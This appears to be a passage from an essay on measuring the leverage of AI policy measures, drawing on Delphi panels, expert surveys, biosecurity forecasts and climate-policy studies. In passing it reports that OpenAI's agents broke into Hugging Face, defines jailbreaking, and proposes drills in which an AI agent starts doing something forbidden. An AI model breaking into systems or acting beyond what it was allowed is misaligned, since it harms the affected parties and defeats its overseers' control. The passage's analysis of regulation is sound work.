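The procedure has changed little since. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected ratings and written reasons from their panel in September 2025. In October and again in November, they showed everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and let people revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and the written reasons help clear up disagreements caused only by people reading a question differently.

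A Delphi study measures what a panel believes and how far its members disagree, but it can't show that they are right. Dalkey and Helmer's experts gave estimates that differed by a factor of 100 at first and by about a factor of 2 at the end, but nobody has been able to check whether the true number lay between 167 and 360. People may converge because they learned something from the others' reasons, or because they got tired of disagreeing with the group.

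In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND, Sackman (1974) concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He thought it might have some value as an informal way to generate ideas, but otherwise wanted researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. RAND kept using the method and now publishes a manual for running such panels, with a checklist for judging their quality.

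Researchers have also tried to improve the method by giving more weight to people who know more. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) used experts' ratings of their own competence to compute the consensus. Saeri and colleagues were stricter and had people rate the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise. Both approaches assume that people can tell how much they know.

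For policy questions without a single correct answer, some researchers prefer a *Policy Delphi*, which aims to bring out the full range of opinion instead of a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues ran one in mid-2024 with 29 European experts. They let new people join in the second round and didn't ask anyone to revise earlier answers, so the study could not produce convergence. They also asked people to score a policy's desirability separately from its probability, which helps explain why two expert panels seem to contradict each other about audits.

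### Two verdicts on audits

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and biological weapons. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures would be effective against particular kinds of risk, and whether it was technically feasible. Incident reports, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release ranked highest.

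*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, reports a three-round Delphi study at RAND with 24 experts based in the United States. The experts answered in January and February 2025, and the study was published in March 2026. This panel put mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

| | Survey of 76 experts | Delphi study of 24 experts |
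|---|---|---|
| What they rated | Measures to reduce risks from general-purpose AI | Categories of law and policy that might change developers' incentives |
| Criteria | Effectiveness and technical feasibility | Desirability and feasibility |
| Best rated | Incident reports and sharing of security information (70–91% agreed they were effective, depending on the risk); risk assessments before release (70–86%); outside audits before release (62–87%) | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
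| Worst rated | No measure stood out as infeasible: at least 91% thought each one technically feasible | Mandatory audits; government restrictions on who may act; mandatory safety standards |

Neither ranking is clear. The ranges for the three leading measures in the survey overlap so much that their order means very little. Voluntary standards led in the RAND panel only because its members doubted them less than the other categories. The members thought most of the categories were of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

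The two groups also judged different things. The survey respondents rated audits themselves, in which an outsider examines a model before its release. The RAND panel rated whether a legal requirement for audits would give developers a reason to behave more safely. An expert can think that a good audit finds dangerous flaws and still expect mandatory audits to become a formality, with companies hiring the least demanding auditors.

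"Feasible" also had different meanings. A measure is technically feasible if somebody knows how to carry it out. Nearly all of the surveyed experts thought every measure on the list met that criterion, so it barely helped separate good measures from bad ones. The RAND panel's criterion wasn't limited to technical feasibility. Romanosky and colleagues link the RAND results to politics, reporting that the panel saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years. They advise decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

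Another difference is that desirability takes a measure's drawbacks into account. Someone who believes that mandatory audits would prevent accidents but also entrench the largest companies could consistently rate them effective and undesirable. The same 24 people might therefore have put audits near the top if they had answered the other questionnaire. Of the meanings of leverage set out earlier, the survey is closer to total effect, and the RAND study is closer to effect weighted by the chance of adoption.

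A better design would ask the same people all of these questions about the same measures. *ROMPER* (Grant and Smart, 2024) describes such a method, a three-round Delphi in which experts rate public policies and the organisers look for consensus on effectiveness and on implementability. If such a panel rated AI audits as highly effective but hard to implement, that would resolve the apparent contradiction, whereas rating them as ineffective would cast doubt on the survey's result.

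Campaigners have a particular reason to want separate scores, because they are trying to change the chance of adoption. Ojanen and colleagues found what they call a desirability-probability gap, in which their experts thought desirable policies, such as more participation by citizens, were less likely to happen. A combined score would push such policies down the list. If every campaigner followed the list and dropped them, the policies would stay unlikely, and the panel would appear to have predicted well.

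The RAND panel's judgments have held up fairly well since early 2025. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, although members have made three serious proposals. Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might depend on states and on voluntary measures, and since the panel met, three states have passed laws and two leading companies have let in outside evaluators. But Illinois enacted mandatory annual audits only 17 months after the panel finished, so a measure that seems to have no chance at the federal level may still be quite feasible in a state.

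### 272 experts and a bundle of measures

Saeri and colleagues ran by far the largest of these Delphi studies. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

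The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their current efforts but add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for four of the five risks the panel rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could let an AI system cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

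| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Mitigation takes about 10 percentage points off both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but the proportional drop is much larger for competitive dynamics, which started lower. That is surprising if races arise from beliefs that are very hard to change. Perhaps the experts think ordinary rules can restrain a race without changing anybody's beliefs, or they had an international agreement in mind.

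Saeri and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because they described the mitigations in a single sentence. They kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would skew the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different packages. They also warn that the risks with the largest reductions aren't necessarily the easiest to reduce, because a high risk has more room to fall and some of the relevant work may already have started.

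Even if everybody had imagined the same package, their answers couldn't be used to rank its parts. Suppose the package contains three measures, and each removes a fixed share of whatever risk the others leave. Together they cut the risk from dangerous capabilities to 12/21.5, or 56 per cent, of its original level. If the measures are equally good, each removes about 18 per cent, because 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.55. But the total would be almost the same if one measure removed 44 per cent and the other two removed nothing. A government that could adopt only one of the three couldn't tell from the panel's answers which to choose.

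Real measures also overlap. An incident-reporting law and an evaluator inside the company might both reveal the same flaw, so either would be valuable alone, but adding the second would help very little. To capture every interaction among *n* measures, a panel would have to estimate the risk under each of 2^*n* combinations, which is 2,048 scenarios for the RAND panel's 11 categories. Asking about each category by itself, plus a baseline, would take only 12 scenarios and still produce a ranking, but it would miss the interactions.

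Saeri and colleagues list among their limitations that they didn't ask which mitigations would work, what these would cost or how easily each risk could be reduced. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that presents the results to a wider public, says that "experts point to" the need for rules and enforcement instead of voluntary action alone, but the researchers drew that conclusion themselves from the size of the risks and from economic theory about companies' incentives. The conclusion may well be correct, though the RAND panel, whose members did rate mandatory and voluntary measures, preferred the voluntary ones.

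The panel's ratings of responsibility also differ from a ranking of where to intervene. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, skill and causal influence, and they note that they did not separate who should act from whose action would be pivotal. Experts gave primary responsibility for most risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and much less to the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and data. This does not imply that the chip supply is a poor place to intervene, because a chip maker may have little moral responsibility for a cyberattack and still be the easiest company for a government to reach.

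### Asking for the effect of named safeguards

The most direct way to ask about a measure's leverage is to have respondents estimate the probability of the same harm with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological risk in 2025. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

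The experts' median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent when they supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 per cent when they supposed that safeguards were also in place.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a shorter memo on the same study, describes the safeguards. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private and protect the models against *jailbreaking*, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

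These answers are more useful than a score on a five-point scale. The safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is 89 per cent of what AI had added. Taken at face value, that would save at least 850 expected lives a year (0.0085 × 100,000), which a government can compare with the cost of screening orders. But the benefit depends on AI reaching the stated ability. If there were only a 20 per cent chance of that by 2028, the figure would be 170 lives, plus whatever the safeguards achieve against less capable AI.

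The main result is still for a combination of measures, though a small one with known contents, so we can't tell from it whether most of the benefit comes from the AI companies or from the DNA suppliers, who aren't part of the AI industry. This matters because DNA screening would still work if somebody stole a model or published its weights.

Most participants in the same study expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the questioning. The experts had said that this achievement would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, so the 0.3 per cent estimate was already out of date when the institute published it.

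This kind of error matters less for conditional estimates, because a reader who learns that AI has passed the test can use the 1.5 per cent figure. But it still reduces confidence in those estimates, because people who were wrong by at least five years about what AI could do may also misjudge how well safeguards will work against it.

In a report for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, Aldred applies the same approach to chips by comparing forecasters' predictions under different AI hardware policies. The forecasters put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the frontier in 2030 at 51 per cent in one case and 68 per cent in the other. The 17-point difference suggests that hardware policy has a good deal of influence on the industry's structure. It doesn't show which policy is better, because having more developers may make the race more dangerous, but a handful of companies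 may hold too much power if there are fewer.

### Who answers, and who checks the answers

People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came mainly through public self-nomination and professional networks. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and got 22 answers in their first round, only two of them from industry.

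Small panels also give imprecise estimates. If 24 people were a random sample of all experts and half of them favoured a measure, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. For 76 people it would be about 11. These panels aren't random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger. In a panel of 24, differences between neighbouring categories are mostly noise, and only the gap between the top and bottom of the RAND list deserves much attention.

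A more basic problem is that nobody ever checks most of the experts' answers against outcomes. When a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check over a year whether it rained on 30 per cent of such days. An expert who calls audits "effective" never gets that feedback. Even the numerical estimates for biological risk are almost impossible to score, because 1.25 per cent a year means an epidemic every 80 years on average, and 0.4 per cent means one every 250. If governments adopt the safeguards, nobody will observe what would have happened without them.

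Checks of experts' forecasting accuracy have been discouraging. Grace and colleagues, who ran a large survey of AI researchers, wrote of their own respondents that "these experts are not accurate forecasters" (quoted in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*). Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that a good general forecaster may lack. Both choices have drawbacks. Asking both groups, as in the biology study, seems the best available option, though it didn't prevent the miss on the virology test.

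Organisers can improve these panels by including questions that will soon have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round of the institute's regular panel, which asked about catastrophes, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The cybercrime forecasts can be checked within a few years. The institute could then give more weight to the accurate forecasters' views on catastrophe, though skill at forecasting cybercrime may not carry over to catastrophes.

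The panels' answers also go out of date quickly. The RAND panel finished before any American state had passed a frontier AI law and more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That breach might have raised the panel's opinion of mandatory measures. None of these panels could have rated waiting periods, caps on research compute or limits on pretraining loss in the forms that companies and researchers proposed in 2026. A measure's low rank on an old list is therefore only weak evidence against it, and nothing can be inferred from its absence.

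### What the menus leave out

The RAND panel chose among legal and policy categories, and the survey of 76 experts covered measures to reduce particular risks. Neither group could vote for changing a company's purpose or for persuading officials that AI is not a race, so their rankings don't test whether Meadows was right to put goals and paradigms near the top of her list.

The panels offer some evidence about the middle of Meadows's list. Incident reports, risk assessments and audits all produce information, and so do incentives to find and disclose risks. The two panels answered different questions, but both favoured information flows, which Meadows ranks sixth. The RAND panel preferred them to mandatory rules, which she ranks higher. Some of that preference may be self-interest, since researchers need information for their work and would benefit from legal protection when they look for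 flaws. It may also reflect a sensible view that officials can't write good rules until they know more.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covered many more options. In October and November 2022 the organisation approached 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term consequences, and 107 replied. They rated 53 possible goals by how they would feel about funding going to each one. Asking about funding comes close to asking about effect per unit of effort, because a funder wants to know what the next dollar will do. The respondents also described their "theory of victory", the overall plan by which they thought humanity could get through the arrival of very powerful AI.

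Later panels should copy the practice of asking experts for their theory of victory. Somebody whose plan is an international agreement will value verification research highly, while somebody who wants one careful country to develop advanced AI first may value chip controls more. A reader who doesn't know their plans sees only the average rating and can't tell whether they disagree about a measure's effects or its purpose. Unfortunately, the survey that covered the most measures also has the oldest answers, collected in the two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

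## What studies of past policies show about measuring leverage

Measuring leverage requires estimating what a policy did, or at least what it would do under stated assumptions, whereas expert panels report what people expect it to do. The best attempts come from outside AI, mostly from environmental policy, where governments have spent decades trying different policies on the same problem.

### Elasticity

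In a simulation, the usual measure of leverage is *elasticity*:

elasticity = percentage change in the outcome ÷ percentage change in the lever

If a 10 per cent rise in petrol prices cuts driving by 3 per cent, the elasticity is −0.3. A modeller can change each lever by 1 per cent in turn and rank the levers by the size of the result. Meadows's list seems to lack this kind of measurement.

Suppose AI developers build 20 dangerously flawed models a year, inspectors catch 80 per cent of them, and each one they miss causes a serious incident:

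incidents = models × (1 − share caught) = 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4

Building 1 per cent fewer flawed models cuts incidents by 1 per cent, an elasticity of 1. Raising the share of flawed models that inspectors catch by 1 per cent, from 80 to 80.8 per cent, cuts incidents by 4 per cent, from 4 to 3.84, an elasticity of −4. Inspection therefore has four times the leverage. But if inspectors caught only 20 per cent of flawed models, the elasticity for inspection would be −0.25, and building fewer flawed models would have more leverage.

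The ranking also depends on the equation. Perhaps the inspectors catch 16 models because they have only enough staff for 16:

incidents = models − capacity = 20 − 16 = 4

In the equation with a fixed capacity, cutting the number of flawed models by 1 per cent reduces incidents by 5 per cent, while raising capacity by 1 per cent reduces them by 4 per cent, so cutting the number of flawed models ranks first. Both equations fit this year's figures perfectly, and their predictions would differ only if something changed. With 24 flawed models, for example, the equation with a fixed share predicts 4.8 incidents and the one with a fixed capacity predicts 8.

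Elasticity also leaves out how much effort a 1 per cent change takes, and it works only for levers that can be expressed as numbers. A modeller can raise a tax by 1 per cent, but not a company's purpose or the belief that AI is a race. Changing either of those would change the model's equations, so testing the effect means building a different model and justifying it.

### Forrester's city

The best-known leverage claim from a simulation is about housing. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Meadows's teacher Jay Forrester modelled the growth and decline of a city over 250 years. He concluded that building subsidised housing for the poor made the city worse, even for them. In the model, the housing took up land that businesses could have used, which reduced the number of jobs, and it attracted more poor people to compete for them. The city did better when it demolished some slum housing to make room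 for businesses. Meadows cited this as a leverage point that people were pushing in the wrong direction, and noted that cities had since torn down many of their housing projects.

Critics objected to the structure of Forrester's model. The city had a fixed area and no suburbs, and the outside world could supply or absorb any number of people without changing. The model therefore didn't account for what happened to poor people who left the city, though they would have to go somewhere if every city followed his advice. Critics also said he relied more on conversations with people who had run cities, including a former mayor of Boston, than on urban statistics. Forrester had varied many of the model's numbers and found that his conclusions rarely changed, but this didn't test whether the equations were right.

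The demolitions don't settle the argument either, since cities had other reasons for them, such as crime and decay. Economists have since measured parts of the question directly. *Do Low-Income Housing Subsidies Increase the Occupied Housing Stock?* (Sinai and Waldfogel, 2005) estimated that three subsidised homes displaced about two private ones, a net gain of about one home. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compared children whose public housing in Chicago was demolished with children in nearby buildings that stayed up. As adults, the displaced children were 9 per cent more likely to have a job and earned 16 per cent more. This gives Forrester's argument some support, but the displaced families received vouchers to rent elsewhere, so the result is evidence against a kind of building rather than against subsidies.

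### Deep by label

Sustainability researchers have used Meadows's list more than anyone else, so their work is a natural place to look for a test of it. In 2020 Christian Dorninger, Abson and colleagues reviewed 301 studies of interventions in food and energy systems and sorted the interventions by depth. They found that 41 per cent targeted parameters, 17 per cent feedbacks, 37 per cent design and only 5 per cent intent. Many of the design interventions were proposals to produce or spread knowledge, which the reviewers attributed to a natural bias among scientists.

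These figures show which interventions researchers study, not which ones work. The reviewers also recorded the outcomes that each study observed or proposed, and these complicate the case for deep levers. Lower emissions and more efficient technology came mostly from interventions on parameters, while changes in norms came mostly from interventions on intent. The reviewers still conclude that researchers need to address deep leverage points much more directly. They may be right, since a change in norms could cut emissions years later, but the review contains no effect sizes that would show this.

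*Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* warns that change may stall unless people attend to goals and paradigms, and it cites Dorninger's review, among other works, in support. A claim can become well established through such citations without anybody measuring it.

Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025), in *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations*, came closer to a test. They surveyed 129 local projects in two nature reserves, one north of Berlin and one south of Paris. The group with the most transformative potential combined shallow and deep levers. One of its projects made a shallow change by rearranging bus timetables to suit residents and tourists, and a deep one by getting towns, transport companies and tourist businesses to plan travel together across administrative borders. Projects that worked mainly on people's values, such as guided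 nature walks, had less potential. The researchers conclude that shallow levers are necessary for transformation but not sufficient.

This is plausible, and it would be a useful correction to the idea that reformers should go straight for paradigms, but the evidence is thin. Dabard and colleagues counted work on deep levers as part of a project's "transformative potential", so purely shallow projects were bound to score badly. The other part of the score was whether a project had strategies for spreading its results. Many value-changing projects lacked these, which is not the same as lacking shallow levers. The projects' own representatives reported the outcomes in a single survey. The published percentages suggest that the top group, which existed only in the German reserve, contained just six projects.

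### Looking for breaks in emissions

The strongest study of outcomes is about climate policy. Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024, and it covers about 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They identified sudden falls in emissions and then looked for policies that could explain them. Most evaluators instead start with a policy and check whether emissions fell afterwards.

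They modelled emissions separately for buildings, electricity, industry and transport. In outline, the model was:

emissions of a country in a year = that country's usual level + changes common to all countries that year + effects of its economy and population + any lasting steps

A machine-learning program tested every country and year for lasting changes in the level of emissions, called breaks, and kept only those that the data clearly supported. It treated a fall across all countries, such as one caused by a worldwide recession, as a common change, and recorded a break when one country's emissions dropped and stayed down for no economic reason. The researchers then searched an OECD database for policies that the country had introduced or tightened shortly before the break.

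The program found 69 breaks, and the team could link 63 successes to policies. INET Oxford's *Background*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, puts the average reduction at 19 per cent and calls it sobering that so few policies achieved cuts this large.

However, 63 out of 1,500 can't be read as a 4 per cent success rate, because several policies often contributed to one success and the method misses small effects. In the slides *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Schwarz, a co-author, puts the smallest detectable effect at about 5 to 10 per cent and says that long-term trends are hard to capture. A policy that cut emissions by 2 per cent a year for ten years would reduce them by 18 per cent in total (1 − 0.98^10), almost as much as the average break, without causing a sudden drop in any year.

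Several scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* raised this problem. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the best example, Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a 2050 target and a system of five-year carbon budgets. The study credits later policies and overlooks the Act. This is a serious gap for anyone testing Meadows's order, because a national target is a goal, and she thought goals worked by producing the rules and numbers below them.

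Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, used a method better suited to slow effects. They counted the 3,917 policies that 43 countries had accumulated between 2000 and 2022 and compared each country's total with its emissions per unit of economic output. Each additional policy was associated with a fall of only 0.055 per cent in that ratio, but together the policies avoided an estimated 27.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the period. Stechemesser's team attributed 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes to the breaks it found.

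Arvanitopoulos and colleagues also found that a country's policies achieved more if it had a long-term emissions target, especially one that set an absolute level, or a dedicated energy or climate ministry. This is about the best evidence available that goals and institutions make the lower levers work better, but it is a correlation. Voters' concern about the climate may lead a country to set a target, create a ministry and cut its emissions. They acknowledge that the search for breaks supports stronger claims about cause.

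### Are parameters weak?

In the *Science* study, taxes and other price incentives sometimes produced major emissions cuts by themselves, while bans on coal power stations or on cars with combustion engines did not. Price incentives also tended to increase the effect of subsidies and regulations, although Meadows used taxes as an example of the weakest kind of lever. According to OECD's *What works* (2025), 70 per cent of the successes combined two or more policies. But Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found faster progress in countries that specialised in fewer types of policy, so more variety isn't automatically better.

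So parameters can't be weak in general, but this only partly contradicts Meadows. A government that taxes carbon for the first time creates a new rule and a new balancing loop, in which companies pay more whenever they pollute more. Only later changes to the tax rate change nothing but a parameter.

Britain comes closest to showing the effect of a price increase alone. Its power companies already paid for their emissions under a European trading scheme, and in 2013 the government added a minimum price. In April 2015 it roughly doubled the tax that enforced this minimum, to about £18 a tonne, and the study found breaks in British electricity emissions in 2015 and 2016. INET Oxford reports that emissions would have been about 43.6 per cent higher without the policies of those years, so the policies cut them by about 30 per cent (1 − 1/1.436). Subsidies for renewable energy, stricter pollution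 standards and an announced end to coal power were also in effect, so nobody can say how much of the cut came from the price.

A simplified calculation shows how a price could have such an effect. A coal power station emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas one about 0.4, a difference of 0.5 tonnes. If electricity from gas costs £10 more per megawatt-hour before the tax, the two cost the same when the carbon price is £10 ÷ 0.5 = £20 a tonne. At £10 a tonne the coal stations still run first and the tax changes little, but at £25 the gas stations run first and emissions fall steeply. The elasticity is therefore close to zero over most of the range and very large around £20.

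This is Meadows's exception for numbers that enter a critical range. It also fits the results from developing countries, where the team found no large cuts in electricity emissions from carbon pricing. The OECD says this was partly because prices were too low. A better rule than "parameters are weak" would be that a parameter does little until it reaches the level at which somebody finds it cheaper to change their behavior. Policymakers who know roughly where that level is can have a large effect by adjusting the parameter.

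Governments also have to keep a carbon price in place after setting it. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* describes how some governments legislated carbon prices and then repealed them after lobbying by powerful interests. In those cases, whether the price survived depended on who had power over the rules.

### Why AI is harder to measure

Stechemesser's team had more than 3,000 yearly emissions figures. Nobody could run a similar study of AI policy today, because there are too few countries and companies to compare. California's SB 53 applied to every large frontier developer from the same day, so no untreated company can serve as a control. Even in a randomized experiment, a policy's effect would be hard to distinguish from luck. If a regulator picked three of six developers at random for audits, there would be 20 possible selections. Even if the three audited companies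 then had the three best safety records, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

Companies also adopt several measures at once. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let in METR's evaluators, adopted its 14-day wait and postponed a pretraining run. If it has fewer incidents next year, nobody will know which of these measures caused the drop.

AI changes faster than anyone can collect data on the effects of a policy. At the recent rate, the length of task that AI models can complete grows tenfold in a year, so differences between 2025 and 2026 reflect changes in the technology as well as in the law. The number of incidents could double even if a law prevented half of those that would otherwise have happened.

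SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so we learn almost nothing about whether it works by comparing the number before and after the law. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without the law and 0.5 per cent with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely without the law (90 per cent) as with it (95 per cent).

Companies also adapt to regulation, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fall just below the American export limits. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that developers split up or relabel their systems to escape strict categories, and that harm then moves to places regulators don't watch. It offers no measured cases, but if this happens, a study of only the regulated systems would report that the policy succeeded.

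Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, agrees that AI rules are too new, and the data too fragmented, for ordinary evaluation. Paz recommends simulating AI rules before anyone adopts them, and borrowing from research on why students drop out of university, where the same sort of adaptation occurs and results arrive every term. A simulation can reveal side effects that its designers had not thought of. But researchers can check a simulated university against real students every few months, and they have no comparable way to check a simulated AI industry. It would be open to the same objections as Forrester's simulated city.

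### Acting before the evidence arrives

A different response is to stop waiting for good measurements. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI behaves like other complex systems, such as financial markets and epidemics, in which many interacting parts produce results that nobody could infer from the parts.

One of their reasons is that AI models gain abilities unpredictably. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected these problems to remain beyond AI for several years. Another reason is that failures can spread. Thousands of products may rely on one underlying model, so a single flaw can appear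 in all of them at once.

If harm spreads like that, the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then it is too late. Closing a border, for example, works best before a disease has arrived, when officials know least about it. Kolt and colleagues say that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from acting early often only adds up.

Whether regulators should act before a harm is proven depends on how fast it grows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI harm is real, that it would do 1 unit of damage if regulators stopped it now, and that stopping it costs 2 units whether or not it is real. If the harm doubles every three months, waiting a year for proof would let the damage reach 16 units. Acting now saves 0.2 × (16 − 1) = 3 units on average, which is more than the cost, even though the action will probably prove unnecessary. If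 the harm doubles every six months, acting now saves only 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6 units, so regulators should wait.

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles. Governments should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, which may mean using automated oversight because human reviewers can't keep up. Rules should adapt as information comes in. Regulators should act on less evidence when risks could spread, for instance by tightening a safety standard after interim tests show a dangerous ability, without waiting for final results.

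These are sensible, but if nobody can predict how a complex system will behave, nobody can be sure what an early intervention will do to it. The harm from intervening can multiply too, if a rule delays a technology whose benefits build on each other. Adaptable rules are also easy to remove. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the frameworks that could change quickly, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The argument is most convincing for interventions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, which are also the ones a regulator can learn from.

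### Tests a regulator could run now

Regulators can measure *intermediate outcomes*, the steps through which a policy is supposed to work, even though nobody can count the catastrophes an audit prevented. For example, a regulator could plant known flaws in a test model and count how many the auditors find. It could also stage a drill in which an AI agent starts doing something forbidden, and time how long the company takes to notice. Such figures are harder to fake than a company's own reports, which can be misleading. Some of the fall in American factories' reported pollution, for instance, happened only on paper. But the figures are worth collecting only if the step matters, and fast detection is of little use if nobody then stops the agent.

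Governments could also stagger the dates on which a rule starts. The existing state laws start at different times, but this helps little because they cover the same developers. Illinois, whose audits begin in 2028, could instead draw lots to decide the order in which six developers start, with one joining every four months. There are 720 possible orders, compared with 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if each company improved when it joined, luck would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers would compare companies in the same month, which removes most of the effect of changing technology. The drawbacks are that the last company goes unaudited for 20 months longer than the first, and that companies may copy one another's improvements before their own audits begin.

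A regulator could get a larger sample by choosing models at random instead of companies. For example, it might give a thorough audit to a randomly chosen half of all new models. If the audits cut the share of models with a serious incident from 30 to 15 per cent, and there were 20 new models a year, the expected difference after three years would be 1.4 times its standard error, which is too small to be convincing. With 50 models a year, it would be 2.2 times. This is an argument for a low compute threshold, because a law that covers more models also produces more evidence about whether it works.

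The easiest improvement is to record predictions in advance. Paz's first principle for studying students is to keep what researchers knew beforehand strictly apart from what they learned later, but people working on AI policy rarely do this. Before New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, its supporters and opponents could each publish the probability that at least one developer will report an incident within the 72-hour limit during the first year, and the probability that some developer will withhold a model from New York. A standard way to score each forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49.

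One accurate forecast proves little, and it doesn't show that the law caused the result. But a series of accurate forecasts would show whose account of the system deserves some trust. The two equations for the inspectors both give four incidents for this year, but they give different results for a year in which the number of flawed models rises to 24. A legislator deciding between more inspectors and fewer models should want a written forecast from each side before that year begins.
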